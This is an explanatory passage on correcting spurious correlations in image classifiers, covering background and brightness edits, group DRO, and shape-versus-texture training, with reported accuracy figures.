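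Swapping backgrounds would not fix the cat-and-dog app, because it would paste lamp-lit animals into other pictures of the same lamp-lit room, and no picture would show sunlight. The developer would have to add the missing brightness levels, for example by multiplying each picture's pixel values by a random factor. This only roughly imitates sunlight, which also changes colours and shadows.

Retraining can improve accuracy even on kinds of background that are not in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects with randomly chosen scenery, and accuracy also improved on objects with paintings as backgrounds. Random scenery may teach a classifier to ignore surroundings in general, but paintings are fairly similar to photographs of places.

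### What it costs

The developer has to know which feature to change. Roder and Schweighofer's annotator spent just over four hours marking the birds in 287 pictures, on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches. Filling the holes precisely mattered little, and using the picture's average colour worked almost as well as using a generator. Marking too few patches as bird did much more harm than filling the holes imprecisely. The method also leaves the object unchanged, so it can't remove a misleading feature in the object.

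Group methods have a similar problem when many attributes might be spurious. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA with five binary attributes: lipstick, as a proxy for gender, and four distractors. Combined with the label, these made 64 groups, and worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender alone. Ten binary attributes and a binary label would make 2,048 groups, or about two images per group on average in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

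Varying many image features at once can't replace knowing which one is spurious. Roder and Schweighofer also tried blending pairs of pictures, pasting patches between them and randomly changing colours. On Waterbirds without the rare groups, these changes lowered the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 33.4% to 15.9%, and on the easiest version of Spawrious from 89.1% to 31.6%. They suspect that the changes made the networks rely more on backgrounds, but they didn't test this.

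Even the right change lowers accuracy on the original data if the feature is useful there. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on a mixture of original and random scenery, accuracy on the original pictures fell slightly, because their scenery helps predict the class. The loss can be much larger for texture. They report results for a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had removed the normal textures. When shape and texture conflicted, this network classified by shape 81.4% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary network, but its accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures was 60.3% instead of 76.0%. Training on both versions kept that accuracy at 74.6% and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to 27.6%. Retraining only the last layer on the altered pictures raised the shape figure to just 34.0%, much less than retraining the whole network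 did.

Ignoring a background feature has no such drawback, but an edit can still accidentally damage the core features, for instance if strong brightening washes out the outline of a white cat's muzzle. The developer would see that damage in the ID score, but would need photographs from the garden to find out whether training on the edited pictures had prepared the app for real sunlight.
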